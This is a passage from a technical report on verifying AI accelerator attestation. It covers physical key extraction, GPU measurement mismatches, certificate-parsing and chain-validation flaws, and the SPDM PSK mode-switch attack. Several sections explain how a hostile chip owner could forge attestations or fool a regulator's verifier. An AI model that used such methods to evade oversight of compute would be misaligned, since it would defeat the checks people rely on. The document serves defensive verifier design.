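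In the most serious result, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) passed NVIDIA's attestation while running an unprotected workload, without exploiting a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they observed the traffic between the CPU and memory of a fully updated Intel server and recovered a key that Intel's attestations depend on. They could then sign any statement about the CPU side and present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

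Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot fix this on current CPUs, and both Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular CPUs in places known to be safe. Either could work for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre. The first suggestion is circular for a regulator who wants attestation to prove where a hostile owner keeps the chips, because it requires the regulator to verify their location first.

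### Honest GPUs that fail attestation

A verifier can also reject a chip that nobody has tampered with. Some Hopper GPUs can repair faulty memory during the diagnostics that precede a return to the manufacturer. The repair programs fuses to permanently disable the bad memory channels, and the GPU can then keep working normally, but its measurements change. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before r550.127.05 do not recognise this change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch. Altered firmware would cause the same kind of error.

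The advisory's title gives the affected range as r550.0 to r550.90.12, but its list also includes 550.113, so a verifier who relied on the title would miss that version.

NVIDIA is right that this isn't a security vulnerability, but false alarms weaken a verifier all the same. Suppose that a regulator checks 100,000 GPUs, of which 1,000 have had this repair and 10 run altered firmware. If all of these fail, the regulator gets 1,010 alarms:

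10 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 1%

When 99 of every 100 alarms are false, inspectors will soon expect an innocent explanation, and a hostile owner can offer one. NVIDIA advises customers to refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that such failures come from a known hardware change. The advisory can confirm that a repair might cause such a failure, but not that a repair caused the failure on a given GPU.

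A better test is to require the newer driver and repeat the attestation. A repaired GPU should then pass, and one that still fails needs an inspection. Ignoring mismatched measurements would let an owner hide a real change, though it would be easier.

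## Errors in reading device certificates

Before a verifier can use a chip's measurements, it has to establish which chip signed them. To do this, it checks a chain of certificates that it receives through the owner's machine. A hostile owner can therefore send altered certificates to the verifier and, in some designs, to the chip.

Certificate code fails in four main ways. It can corrupt memory while parsing, interpret the same bytes differently from another program, accept a chain it should reject, or use a key's parameters without checking them.

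An X.509 certificate has a body, the name of a signature algorithm, and a signature over the body. The body names the holder and the issuer, gives the certificate's validity period, and contains the holder's public key. It ends with extensions, which are optional fields for other information. One extension, basicConstraints, has a flag that marks the holder as a certificate authority (CA).

### Lengths inside lengths

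X.509 describes its fields in a notation called ASN.1 and encodes them as bytes using the Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER). Each element has a type tag, a length and a value, and the value may contain further elements. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) explains that a length of up to 127 fits in one byte. For longer values, the first length byte is between 81 and 84 in hexadecimal, and its last digit is the number of length bytes that follow.

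The value of an extension is itself ASN.1, wrapped in a string of raw bytes. A long one might begin like this:

| Byte (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 04 | Tag: a string of raw bytes |
| 81 | One more length byte follows |
| C8 | The length is 200 |
| 30 | Tag: a sequence of further elements |
| 81 | One more length byte follows |
| C5 | The length is 197 |

The outer string has room for 200 bytes. The tag and length of the sequence inside it take up three of them, so the sequence's content can be at most 197 bytes, which is the value of the last byte.

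Suppose the last byte were FA, or 250. The certificate may well be long enough for that. A parser that compares the length only with the end of the certificate would accept it and treat the next 53 bytes as part of this extension, although they belong to another field. At every level of nesting, the parser has to compare each length with the number of bytes left in the element that directly encloses it. The CA flag, for example, is nested inside seven elements.

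wolfSSL, a library for small devices, had an error of this kind. It implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and a lot of other software reuses the certificate parsers in TLS libraries. Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, lists the error as CVE-2026-5188, one of 21 flaws that the release fixed in April. In the extension for alternative names, an entry could claim to be longer than the sequence around it. That made the parser's count of remaining bytes wrap round, as an unsigned number does when a program subtracts too much from it. The flaw is in wolfSSL's original ASN.1 parser, which is off by default.

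### The 2018 overflow in AMD's firmware TPM

A TPM usually stores the certificate for its endorsement key (EK) in its non-volatile memory. In AMD's firmware TPM, the command that creates a primary key called EkCheckCurrentCert, a function that read the stored certificate. Cfir Cohen of Google's cloud security team found that the code copied a tag-length-value structure onto the stack without the necessary bounds checks, according to The Register's *Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches* (2018). A crafted certificate could overwrite the stack and let an attacker run code in the TPM.

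AMD's security processor also lacked the usual defences against this, such as randomised memory addresses and a ban on executing data, so The Register called exploitation trivial. The extracts in Firmware Security's *AMD PSP vuln* (2018) show that Cohen had concentrated on AMD's own code where it diverged from the TPM specification. A vendor that repairs every error in its copy of the reference code can therefore still have an overflow in the code it added.

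Cohen called the flaw "remote code execution" in the title, which caused some confusion. In a clarification quoted in Firmware Security's *a bit more on AMD PSP vuln*, Cohen explained that "remote" meant running code on the TPM from the host, and that an attacker still needed access to the host. AMD said an attacker would first need to access the motherboard and modify its flash memory. Dino Dai Zovi of the security company Capsule8 thought privileged access to the host would also be enough.

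A hostile owner has both. AMD accepted that such an attacker could access what the TPM protects, including its cryptographic keys. An owner with the EK can also impersonate the TPM on another computer. AMD had a fix ready ten weeks after Cohen's report, but computer makers had not yet distributed it when Cohen published the flaw in January 2018.

### Two overflows that chain checking hardly reaches

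Two overflows that became public in January 2026 look similar, and a regulator searching a catalogue for certificate flaws would probably find both. Neither poses much threat to code that only checks certificate chains.

CVE-2025-13151 is in libtasn1, a GNU library for ASN.1. According to libtasn1's *CVE-2025-13151*, the project's own notice, one function joins two names with a full stop between them. Each name can have 64 characters, and C ends a string with a zero byte:

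64 + 1 + 64 + 1 = 130 bytes

The buffer has 129 bytes, so the zero byte can fall just past the end. But the names normally come from the program's own definition of the data format, which an attacker does not supply. The project rates the severity as low and considers exploitation highly unlikely.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-13151* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 (high), as one that can be attacked over a network without any privileges. CERT/CC's *Stack-based buffer overflow in libtasn1 versions v4.20.0 and earlier* (2026) takes a middle view, that the impact is limited but the input is potentially untrusted. The libtasn1 project has the better argument, since an attacker who can rewrite a program's format definitions would gain little from a one-byte overflow.

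CVE-2025-15467, in the widely used TLS library OpenSSL, is a much more serious bug. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, explains that OpenSSL copied a starting value for decryption from a message into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking that it fit. OpenSSL did this before authenticating the message, so an attacker needs no valid key. However, the messages are in CMS, a format for signed and encrypted data such as secure email, and checking a certificate chain does not involve decrypting CMS messages.

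OpenSSL's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing*, a later correction, adds a second type of encrypted CMS message to those affected. A verifier is exposed if another part of its software decrypts such messages from outside, which can be hard to rule out in a large product. CIRCL's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing* (2026) lists dozens of affected Siemens products, mostly network equipment but also an AI inference server.

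Three less severe type confusion flaws in the same OpenSSL advisory come from code that used an ASN.1 value without first checking its tag. The likely result is a crash.

### Two readings of one certificate

Mbed TLS's *X.509 CA bit forgery via invalid basicConstraints extension* (2026) describes two errors in Mbed TLS, another library for small devices. Both concern the flag that marks a certificate's holder as a CA, and they share the number CVE-2026-49300.

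The first error is a missing check that an inner length fits within the element around it. If the sequence in basicConstraints ran past the end of its byte string, Mbed TLS read into the bytes that followed and could find a CA flag there. Many other parsers ignore such a broken extension and treat the certificate holder as an ordinary user or device. The second error is a deliberate leniency, kept for historical reasons. Mbed TLS accepted an integer in place of the Boolean CA flag, so an extension that contained only a limit on the chain's length could also make it treat the holder as a CA.

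The harm arises when two programs read the same certificate differently. In the advisory's example, a separate service examines new trusted certificates before a device accepts them. The service lets ordinary users add a certificate for one name, but only administrators may add a CA. If a user submits a certificate that the service reads as ordinary but the device reads as a CA, that user can then authenticate to the device under any name.

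New versions fix both errors. Until users update, the Mbed TLS project suggests using its own parser for both steps so that the two readings cannot differ. An NVIDIA team, Project Vanessa, is among the credited finders.

### Chains that should fail

After parsing, a validator must check that each certificate's issuer signed it, that each issuer was allowed to issue certificates, and that the chain ends at a root it already trusts. wolfSSL has a function for this, wolfSSL_X509_verify_cert, which imitates OpenSSL's so that programs can switch libraries with little rewriting. In 2026, it had three flaws that let false chains through.

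CVE-2026-5501, fixed in April, let an attacker insert a genuine certificate whose holder was not a CA. The function then accepted another certificate below it in the chain without checking that certificate's signature. According to Solar Designer's list, anyone with a free certificate from a trusted CA could therefore forge a website certificate for any name, with any public key and arbitrary bytes as its signature.

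The other two became public in June. OSV's *CVE-2026-11310* explains that the function temporarily loaded the intermediate certificates the other side supplied and failed to remove them before looking for a trusted root, so one of them could serve as the root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11999* (2026) describes a chain deeper than the function's limit, which is 100 by default. The function reached the limit before it found a root, but reported success because the last link it had checked was valid.

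wolfSSL's own TLS connections do not use this function and were safe from all three. The flaws are critical for programs that call it directly with certificates from a stranger, and an attestation verifier may well do that, since it often receives the chain inside a report instead of through a TLS connection.

Suppose a regulator's verifier trusted a chip maker's root and still used a version of the function from before the April fix. An owner with one genuine chip could put that chip's certificate in the middle of the chain and add a certificate for an invented chip below it. Certificates are public, so the owner would not have to extract any key. The owner would have the invented chip's key on their own computer and could use it to sign whatever measurements the regulator wanted to see.

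CVE-2026-5263 is in wolfSSL's main certificate code. A certificate authority (CA) can limit the names for which a subordinate CA may issue certificates. wolfSSL read those limits for URIs but did not enforce them. A chip maker might rely on such a limit to let a contractor's factory certify only one product line.

### Parameters that the attacker chooses

An elliptic-curve key pair consists of a secret number *d* and a public point *Q*, related by

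*Q* = *dG*

Here *G*, the generator, is a fixed point specified with the curve. Nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* and *G* on an ordinary computer. Most certificates name a standard curve, which determines *G*, but the format also allows a certificate to list all the curve's parameters.

Windows 10 accepted certificates of the second kind. When it compared one with a trusted CA's, it matched *Q* but did not check the generator *G*, as Packet Storm explains. This flaw, CVE-2020-0601, let an attacker keep the CA's real *Q*, choose a different generator for which they knew a matching secret number, and sign certificates that Windows accepted as the CA's. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which discovered the flaw, warns in *Patch Critical Cryptographic Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Clients and Servers* (2020) that attackers could fake secure web connections, signed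 email and signed programs. Microsoft's patch was the only known remedy.

People drew different lessons from the flaw. ITPro's *NSA hands serious flaw to Microsoft rather than use it* quotes Neal Ziring of the NSA as saying that "the technology and standards are sound" and that one implementation needed repair. ImperialViolet's *Picking parameters* (2022) blames the standard, because the 1998 rules for encoding curves offered 27 named curves but also allowed arbitrary ones. The blogger has never known anyone to use that option for anything useful, and it had recently caused an endless loop in OpenSSL's certificate parser, a bug that years of fuzzing had apparently missed. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda similarly argues that fixed parameters make whole classes of attack impossible.

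ImperialViolet's position is the more useful one for device certificates. A chip maker issues all the certificates in its scheme and knows which curve it uses, so the verifier can refuse any certificate that defines its own curve parameters and still accept every legitimate one.

A verifier should be just as strict about algorithms. CVE-2026-5194, the most severe of wolfSSL's April flaws, let the library accept signatures over digests that were too short for the key type. The shorter the digest, the easier it is to find a different certificate that the same signature fits. Lutra Security's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and says the attacker must know the CA's public key, which hardly limits attacks because CAs publish those keys. For elliptic-curve certificates, the flaw affects builds that also support EdDSA or ML-DSA, two newer signature schemes.

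Developers can also misunderstand a setting. According to Mbed TLS's *Signature algorithm restrictions not enforced on certificate chain* (2026), the list of permitted algorithms for a connection does not apply to the certificate chain, which has its own list. Mbed TLS rates this as low severity and responded by rewriting the documentation. To ban an old algorithm, a regulator would have to set both lists.

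### What device certificates add

A website's certificate mainly ties a key to a name. A DICE certificate also carries firmware measurements, in an extension defined by the Trusted Computing Group. The extension can hold hashes, version numbers and flags for states such as debug mode, and all its fields are optional. General-purpose libraries normally return its raw bytes without interpreting them, so developers have to write a second parser, which must check nested lengths just as the first does.

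That second parser also needs a rule for missing fields. If it treats a missing debug flag as debugging being off, a chip whose firmware omits the flag may appear safer than it is. If the issuer did not mark the extension as critical, an ordinary library accepts the chain without checking the measurements. A verifier that relied only on the library's result would identify the device but not the firmware it was running.

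The device also writes part of the certificate chain at every boot, and code that writes certificates has bugs too. Mbed TLS's *Null pointer dereference when setting a distinguished name* (2026) describes one in a function that prepares the holder's name. If the device ran out of memory during the call, the function could copy data to address zero, and Mbed TLS lists arbitrary code execution as the possible result. Caliptra uses fixed-length templates, which leave such code much less to do.

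Several of the library advisories assume that a trusted CA will not issue malformed certificates, but this assumption is weaker when devices issue their own. According to the Mbed TLS advisory, for example, CVE-2026-49300 is harmless to applications that accept certificates only from a trusted CA. In a DICE chain, the last few CAs are layers of firmware in the owner's machine, and an owner who takes over one of those layers can issue any malformed certificate they choose.

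In SPDM, the responder can ask the requester for a certificate, and some devices also let the requester store certificates in them. The device that is supposed to be the root of trust then parses bytes that the owner may have written. Requesting a certificate can itself create the exposure, as with CVE-2025-66199, a minor flaw in OpenSSL's January advisory. A compressed certificate could make the recipient allocate about 22 MiB of memory per connection, and servers were vulnerable to their clients only if they requested client certificates. libspdm can use either OpenSSL or Mbed TLS to handle certificates, so flaws in those libraries can end up in device firmware, depending on which functions the product calls.

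### Bugs in the chip and bugs in the verifier

AMD's overflow was in the device, so an owner had to attack a real TPM with vulnerable firmware, and each attack yielded the secrets of only that TPM. The wolfSSL chain flaws would be in the verifier, where a single error can make it accept any forged device, including chips that were never manufactured, even if the attestation keys in real chips are secure.

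These errors are easier to fix in the verifier than in the chip, though. A regulator can update its own server within hours, while a fix for a chip depends on the manufacturer, the server maker and an owner who may not want it. A regulator that keeps every certificate chain and attestation report it receives can also recheck them with the corrected software to find which chips it wrongly accepted. If it stored only the pass or fail results, it would have to ask every owner to attest again.

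The regulator may also have to believe reports of verifier bugs quickly. A hostile owner can test malformed certificates on a private copy of the library the verifier uses, so the regulator might see no failed attempts before the one that works.

### Comparing validators with one another

Certificate validators are hard to test automatically because a faulty one often accepts a bad certificate without crashing. Differential testing addresses this by giving the same certificate to several validators. If they disagree, at least one is probably wrong.

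In 2014 Chad Brubaker and colleagues ran a large-scale test of popular TLS libraries using Frankencerts, synthetic certificates assembled at random from parts of real ones. They found 208 discrepancies among the libraries. Two libraries, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL, let anyone with a valid certificate in the oldest X.509 format, which has no CA flag, act as a CA. The test also covered Mbed TLS and wolfSSL, then called PolarSSL and CyaSSL. Twelve years later, Mbed TLS could still accept an ordinary certificate as a CA certificate.

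*Chai* (2026) uses AI agents to apply the method to X.509 and to two formats for login data, JWT and SAML. It first searches for inputs on which libraries disagree, then traces each disagreement into the applications that use those libraries. The researchers report more than 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs, all of which they confirmed. The X.509 findings include a critical bypass of chain validation in wolfSSL, a flaw that made a major browser's TLS library ignore a constraint, and a chain-validation error in a library that major Linux distributions include. In every library finding, across all three formats, the library accepted something it should have rejected. This is the dangerous kind of error for attestation, and normal use never reveals it because honest devices send valid certificates.

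A regulator could use the same idea in daily operation by running two unrelated validators and accepting a chip only if both accept its chain and identify the same certificates as belonging to CAs. A forged certificate would then have to produce the same wrong result in both. This does not conflict with Mbed TLS's advice to use one parser throughout, which addresses systems where each parser makes a different part of the decision. Some legitimate but slightly malformed certificates would cause false alarms, but a manufacturer can avoid most of these by testing its certificates against both validators before shipping any chips.

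Differential testing cannot find an error that all the validators share, so a parser with a machine-checked proof would be a better reference than another ordinary library. Differential testing also needs at least two programs that read the same format. Many programs read basic X.509, but the only parser for a chip maker's own measurement extension may be the one the chip maker wrote. A regulator that wanted a second parser would need the full definition of the format and would probably have to pay somebody to write one.

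## The SPDM protocol and its reference code

One component of a server uses SPDM to fetch another's certificates and measurements. Even if the requesting component checks every certificate correctly, it can reach a wrong conclusion when the protocol lets an attacker combine steps that do not belong together. SPDM has many steps, and Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023), in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, judged its internal logic more complex than TLS 1.3's. Before their study, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper.

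### The messages in an exchange

The requester starts every exchange, and the responder answers.

| Request | What the responder returns |
|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The protocol versions it supports |
| GET_CAPABILITIES | Flags for the operations it supports, such as certificates or pre-shared keys |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | The cryptographic algorithms for this connection |
| GET_DIGESTS | Hashes of its certificate chains |
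| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain |
| CHALLENGE, with a nonce | A signature over the nonce and the conversation |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS, with a nonce | Measurements, with a signature if the requester asks for one |
| KEY_EXCHANGE or PSK_EXCHANGE | Its half of the set-up for an encrypted session |

The first three requests open the connection, and the requester can then skip to the last row. If it already has a certificate that matches one of the hashes, it does not need to fetch the chain again.

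Both sides keep transcripts of the messages so far, joined in a fixed order. The responder signs a transcript instead of a single reply, so if someone on the bus removes the strongest algorithms from the negotiation, the two sides' transcripts differ and the signature check fails.

The standard recommends a successful CHALLENGE before the first request for measurements. Cremers and colleagues found that this step made no difference to their proofs about measurements, because a signed measurement reply already authenticates the responder. A verifier should require signed measurements, because an unsigned reply provides no authentication, even after a successful CHALLENGE.

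### Three ways to set up a session

In certificate mode, the two sides exchange temporary public keys and use the Diffie-Hellman method to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute. Anyone can take part in this exchange, so the responder signs the transcript with the private key that matches its certificate. The requester stays anonymous unless the responder asks it to authenticate, in which case it signs the transcript in its final message, FINISH.

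The mode with pre-shared public keys uses the same messages. The manufacturer has already given each device the other's public key, so neither has to send a certificate.

In the third mode, the manufacturer gives both devices the same pre-shared symmetric key (PSK). The requester sends PSK_EXCHANGE and later PSK_FINISH. Each side proves its identity by showing that it knows the PSK, without signing anything.

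All three modes derive their keys in the same way:

handshake secret = HMAC(fixed value, starting secret)

finished key = key derived from the handshake secret, the sender's role and the transcript

proof = HMAC(finished key, transcript)

The starting secret is the PSK in PSK mode and the Diffie-Hellman result in the other two. In PSK mode, a correct proof identifies the requester because only a holder of the PSK can compute it. In certificate mode, a correct proof shows only that the sender took part in the key exchange, and the sender could be anyone.

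### The 2023 study and its four models

Cremers and colleagues analysed SPDM 1.2.1 with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. The user describes the protocol as rules, each giving the conditions for one step and its result, and writes the statements to prove, called lemmas. Tamarin's attacker can read, drop, change and insert any message, but cannot break the cryptography. Tamarin may prove a lemma, return a sequence of steps that violates it, run out of memory, or never finish.

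One lemma covers mutual authentication. If a party completes a handshake, another party in the opposite role must have taken part with the same secret and transcript.

The standard has no diagram showing which steps may follow which, so the researchers had to work this out from almost 200 pages of prose. The whole project took six to seven person-months. Tamarin could not handle all of SPDM at once, so they wrote four models, one for certificates and measurements outside a session and one for each of the three ways to set up a session.

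Cremers and colleagues proved the main properties in each model, including the authenticity of measurements, mutual authentication and the secrecy of the handshake secret. Each of these proofs took about four minutes at most. They also proved that stealing a session's current key does not expose its earlier keys, but only in a restricted model where a party could take each step just once per session.

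The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledged, is that four separate proofs cannot rule out an attack that uses messages from two modes. A proof about the whole protocol seemed beyond any existing method.

### The mode-switch attack

The same researchers, Cremers, Dax and Naska, then built the whole model anyway. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024) describes the model, which has 71 rules, 42 lemmas and about 3,800 lines and took another three to four person-months. The researchers expected SPDM to be secure and only the proof to be difficult, but when they tried to prove mutual authentication in PSK mode, Tamarin returned a counterexample.

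In the counterexample, an attacker who holds no keys starts a session in certificate mode. The responder does not yet need to know who the requester is. The two compute a shared Diffie-Hellman secret, as the protocol intends, so the attacker knows the handshake secret and the finished keys. The attacker then ends the handshake with the final message of PSK mode instead of certificate mode.

The responder accepts that message because it does not record which mode the session began in and stores the keys from both modes in the same place. Its PSK code therefore finds a finished key and successfully verifies the attacker's proof with it. The code treats the key as derived from the PSK, although it came from the Diffie-Hellman exchange with the attacker.

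The transcript should have exposed the switch, but it didn't. A PSK transcript normally contains the two messages that open a PSK session. Neither message existed here, so the responder left both places empty and computed its HMAC over the rest, and the attacker could do the same.

The responder now has an encrypted session with an unauthenticated party, which it treats as the device that shares its PSK. Cremers and colleagues confirmed this on version 2.3.1 of libspdm, using DMTF's own emulator and an unmodified responder. The flaw dated back to version 1.0.0, from December 2021.

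According to OSV's *DMTF-2023-0001* (2023), CVE-2023-31127 affects only responders that support both kinds of key exchange, require mutual authentication, and use the variant of PSK mode that ends with PSK_FINISH. It does not affect requesters.

The attack does not forge the chip's identity or its measurements, because the responder still signs correctly with its own key. A regulator who only reads attestations would therefore be unaffected. The risk is to chips that act on commands. If a chip accepted usage licences only from a manufacturer's server that shared a PSK with it, the chip's owner could have posed as that server and issued a licence without knowing the PSK. If the chip instead shared its PSK with the owner's host computer, the owner could probably read the PSK there and would not need the flaw.

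### Why the separate models missed it

The 2023 model of PSK mode contained no certificate-mode steps, so Tamarin could not check a run that starts in one mode and ends in the other. Each proof was correct for its own model, but none of the four models covered a product that supports both modes, as general-purpose code in a CPU or the Linux kernel is likely to.

A single large model might have missed the attack as well. Some verification tools encourage users to describe each role as a sequence, in which the responder receives PSK_EXCHANGE and then waits for PSK_FINISH. This assumes that PSK_FINISH can only follow PSK_EXCHANGE, which rules out the attack. Cremers and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each step and allowed that step wherever the standard did. They suggest rechecking earlier proofs about payment card, Bluetooth and other large protocols for the same hidden assumption.

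Tamarin's automatic mode did not find the attack within four hours because it got stuck in other parts of the search. The researchers found the counterexample while guiding the proof by hand. They later wrote a narrow lemma that lets Tamarin reproduce the attack quickly. The lemma is useful for testing a fix, but writing one like it requires knowing what to look for.

### The fix and the second proof

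libspdm already had a yes-or-no flag, use_psk, which mainly told the requester which kind of session to start. The researchers proposed that the responder set the flag too and check it before accepting a final message.

| Session began with | PSK_FINISH | FINISH |
|---|---|---|
| PSK_EXCHANGE | Accept | Reject |
| KEY_EXCHANGE | Reject | Accept |

A single flag cannot distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys, since both use KEY_EXCHANGE. The researchers consider storing the exact mode better engineering, and it would also guard against a switch between the two.

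They also recommend that SPDM use a distinct label when deriving each kind of key, as TLS 1.3 does. Labels would make the protocol much easier to analyse, but a label alone would not have stopped this attack, because the responder used a stored key when PSK_FINISH arrived instead of deriving it again.

With the flag in the model, Tamarin proved all the main properties in under three hours on a machine with 756 GB of memory. The longest proof search had 261 steps, compared with 53 in the 2023 study. Of the 42 lemmas, 13 state security properties, 14 help Tamarin find the proofs, and 15 check that the model can complete normal exchanges. Without these checks, a mistake in the rules that prevents any session from finishing could go unnoticed, and every statement about finished sessions would be trivially true.

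The properties cover responder authentication, measurement integrity, and mutual authentication and secrecy of the handshake secret in all three modes. They hold against an attacker who controls the network and can get a certificate authority to issue false certificates for honest devices.

Integrity of measurements here means only that if a requester accepts a set of measurements, the responder sent exactly those. Whether they describe the firmware correctly depends on the code that took them, so a chip with compromised firmware can send false measurements even if the protocol is secure.

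### Whether the specification was at fault

DMTF fixed the flaw in libspdm 2.3.2 on 2 May 2023, about two months after the researchers' report, and published the advisory six days later. The advisory places the flaw in libspdm and states that the specification "does not contain this vulnerability". NVD's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, last modified in June 2026, still has that sentence.

Cremers and colleagues disagree. They checked the attack against the text of version 1.2.1 and concluded that the standard allowed every step. DMTF then changed the text. According to the researchers, version 1.3.0 includes instructions in two places for the responder to check the mode before accepting a final message. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* dates that version to 28 June 2023, seven weeks after the advisory.

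The researchers have the better case, because version 1.2.1 had no explicit rule against the switch, and a developer who followed its procedure for checking the hash got a match. DMTF could answer that a sensible reader would always have understood PSK_FINISH to follow PSK_EXCHANGE, and that the new text only makes this explicit. The advisory's statement that the session hashes "would be expected to fail" suggests such a reading. But a security standard has to specify how a device handles messages that a sensible partner would not send.

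A Rust implementation of SPDM had the same flaw. The Rust code was in the GitHub account of Jiewen Yao, the Intel engineer who started libspdm, so the two implementations may not be independent readings of the standard. The Rust case also shows that a memory-safe language does not protect against this kind of error, because every memory access in the attack is valid.

If the standard was at fault, a company that wrote its own SPDM code should test its responder. A company that read only the advisory would conclude that it had nothing to check.

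The advisory is also unclear about which versions are affected. Its first lines place the flaw in releases "prior to version 2.3.1", but the researchers demonstrated the attack on 2.3.1 itself, and OSV lists that version as affected. A verifier that sets a minimum version should therefore require 2.3.2 or later.

### CVE-2023-32690: an unchecked exponent

On 1 June 2023, DMTF disclosed CVE-2023-32690, the flaw in the requester's timeout. The number that libspdm failed to check is an exponent, called CTExponent:

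timeout = 2^CTExponent microseconds

An exponent of 20 gives a timeout of about one second. A C program can compute a power of two by shifting the number 1 left by the exponent. For a 64-bit number, the C standard does not define the result if the exponent is 64 or more, and the compiled program may do anything. Many processors wrap the shift count, treating a shift of 64 as a shift of 0, so an exponent of 64 would give a timeout of one microsecond and the requester would give up at once.

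CVE Program's *Responder can Invoke Undefined Behavior in libspdm Requester* (2023) suggests that users who cannot install version 2.3.3 stop communicating with any device that sends a timeout exponent of 64 or more. This prevents the undefined behaviour, but it still allows an exponent of 63, which gives a wait of about 292,000 years, so a much lower limit would be safer.

The same record gives the flaw a score of 5.7, compared with 7.5 in Vulners' entry. The score is lower because it is for an attack from an adjacent network that requires some action by a user. The lower score is more realistic for a server, where the requester and the responder usually communicate over an internal bus.

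### How DMTF tests libspdm, and who uses it

Yao began the code in May 2020 as a proof of concept for EDK II, the boot firmware project, and donated it to DMTF in early 2021. In slides for DMTF, Yao and Steven Bellock of NVIDIA count 52 contributors and 2,362 commits. According to DMTF's project page, the core allocates no memory while it runs. This eliminates one common source of use-after-free bugs but does not prevent buffer overflows.

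The slides list an unusually thorough set of tests for firmware code:

- unit tests, with a weekly measurement of how much of the code they reach
- fuzzing with random inputs
- two static analysers, Coverity and CodeQL, which look for errors without running the program
- CBMC, a tool that checks C code mathematically within set limits
- attempts by security teams at Intel and NVIDIA to break the code
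- tests of a complete exchange in an emulator.

The next line reads, "Despite the above libspdm has had two CVEs."

The mode switch was easy to miss because nothing crashes and each of the two final messages works correctly in its own mode, so a test of either one passes. To notice the error, a tester would have to send the wrong final message and know that the responder should refuse it. The exponent is a more ordinary mistake. CBMC can check for shifts that are too large, so presumably nobody had applied that check to that code.

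The code has also had more defects than the two CVEs cover. DMTF's *Releases* records that version 3.3.0, from April 2024, fixed "several potential buffer overflow issues", including some in the code for certificate requests and for messages sent in pieces. None of these issues has a CVE number under DMTF's name. In the same release, the project joined OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects.

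Until version 2.3.3, libspdm also put two fields of the GET_CSR message in the wrong order. Testing a libspdm requester against a libspdm responder would not have revealed the defect, because both used the same order. The corrected version can no longer send that message to an older one.

One new CVE has appeared since October 2025. CVE-2026-61810, which DMTF published on 11 November 2026 with a score of 6.0, concerns optional data fields that SPDM 1.4 added to the final handshake messages. In the record's title, DMTF this time names the specification, saying that it does not define precisely enough how the transcript covers those fields. Two products that interpret this differently may fail to connect. If a product leaves the fields out of the transcript, an attacker on the bus could presumably change them without detection.

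Besides EDK II and NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver, projects that use libspdm include the QEMU emulator, Arm's reference code for confidential computing and wolfSSL. The OpenBMC project, which develops open-source firmware for management controllers, plans to add it. DMTF's list does not give the version of libspdm in each project, so a regulator would have to ask for it.

Of the two flaws from 2023, only the exponent flaw could affect the NVIDIA driver, which acts as the requester. A hostile owner can replace the driver anyway. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a separate implementation of part of SPDM 1.1 for NVIDIA firmware, written in SPARK, a language designed for proving properties of code.

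DMTF's reporting process lets companies that use its standards or code in products register to receive fixes before disclosure, which gives chip makers time to update their firmware. An AI company that builds its own servers might also qualify, and it would then learn of a flaw in its chips before the public did.

### Outside the proof

The proof assumes that the requester and responder are both honest and that the attacker sits between them. In an AI server, the requester usually runs on the owner's machine, so a hostile owner would control one of the parties assumed to be honest, and the encrypted session would not protect anything from them. A regulator can still rely on signed measurements, but only if it supplies the nonce and checks the signature and transcript itself.

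Vendor-defined messages are the largest gap within the protocol. SPDM lets vendors add their own requests, with few restrictions on what those requests do. A request that reuses a secret from the protocol can break guarantees proved with Tamarin for the standard messages. Cremers and colleagues recommend that vendors treat these requests as ordinary data inside a session and give them no access to the protocol's keys.

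Provisioning, the step that gives a device its keys and certificates, is mostly up to the manufacturer. A device has eight certificate slots. Slot 0 should change only in a trusted place such as a factory, but a requester can write to the other seven remotely. Version 1.2.1 did not specify which requesters may do this, or whether the device must ask for the certificate first. The researchers want devices to refuse all such writes by default. In a chip that accepted these writes from any authenticated requester, the mode switch could have let an owner install a certificate.

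Devices with little memory may keep certificates from one connection and reuse them in the next. SPDM authenticates keys, and a certificate does not have to include the identifier of the device that holds the key. Cremers and colleagues warn that a requester could claim one device's identifier and authenticate with another's stored certificate. If a device checks a certificate's validity only when first storing it, the device may also keep accepting the certificate after it expires.

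PSK mode is more vulnerable to replayed messages when the responder chooses not to send a nonce, because protection then depends on the session number. Each side contributes only two bytes to that number, or 65,536 possible values. A hostile owner can restart a chip often enough for a number to recur. The 2023 study recommends requiring the responder to send a nonce.

The proof also doesn't cover later versions of the protocol. Hilland and Henning (2025), in *Updates On SPDM Specifications*, list event notifications, multiple keys per device and generic certificates among the additions in version 1.3, and post-quantum cryptography as the main one in 1.4. Version 1.3 also lets a requester install any number of public keys during a protocol run, although the researchers had already criticised 1.2's rules for installing certificates as too lax. CVE-2026-61810 is in a part that 1.4 added, so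 it could not have appeared in a model of 1.2.

Finally, Tamarin checked rules that the researchers wrote by hand, not the C code that devices run. A message in the model is an abstract term with no length, so the model cannot represent a buffer overflow or a shift by 64 places. Ruling out such errors requires a proof about the code itself. The researchers also left out messages sent in pieces, which can't be expressed at that level of abstraction, and version 3.3.0 of the reference code fixed a potential overflow in the code that handles them.

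## Fuzzing TPMs, SPDM code and attestation firmware

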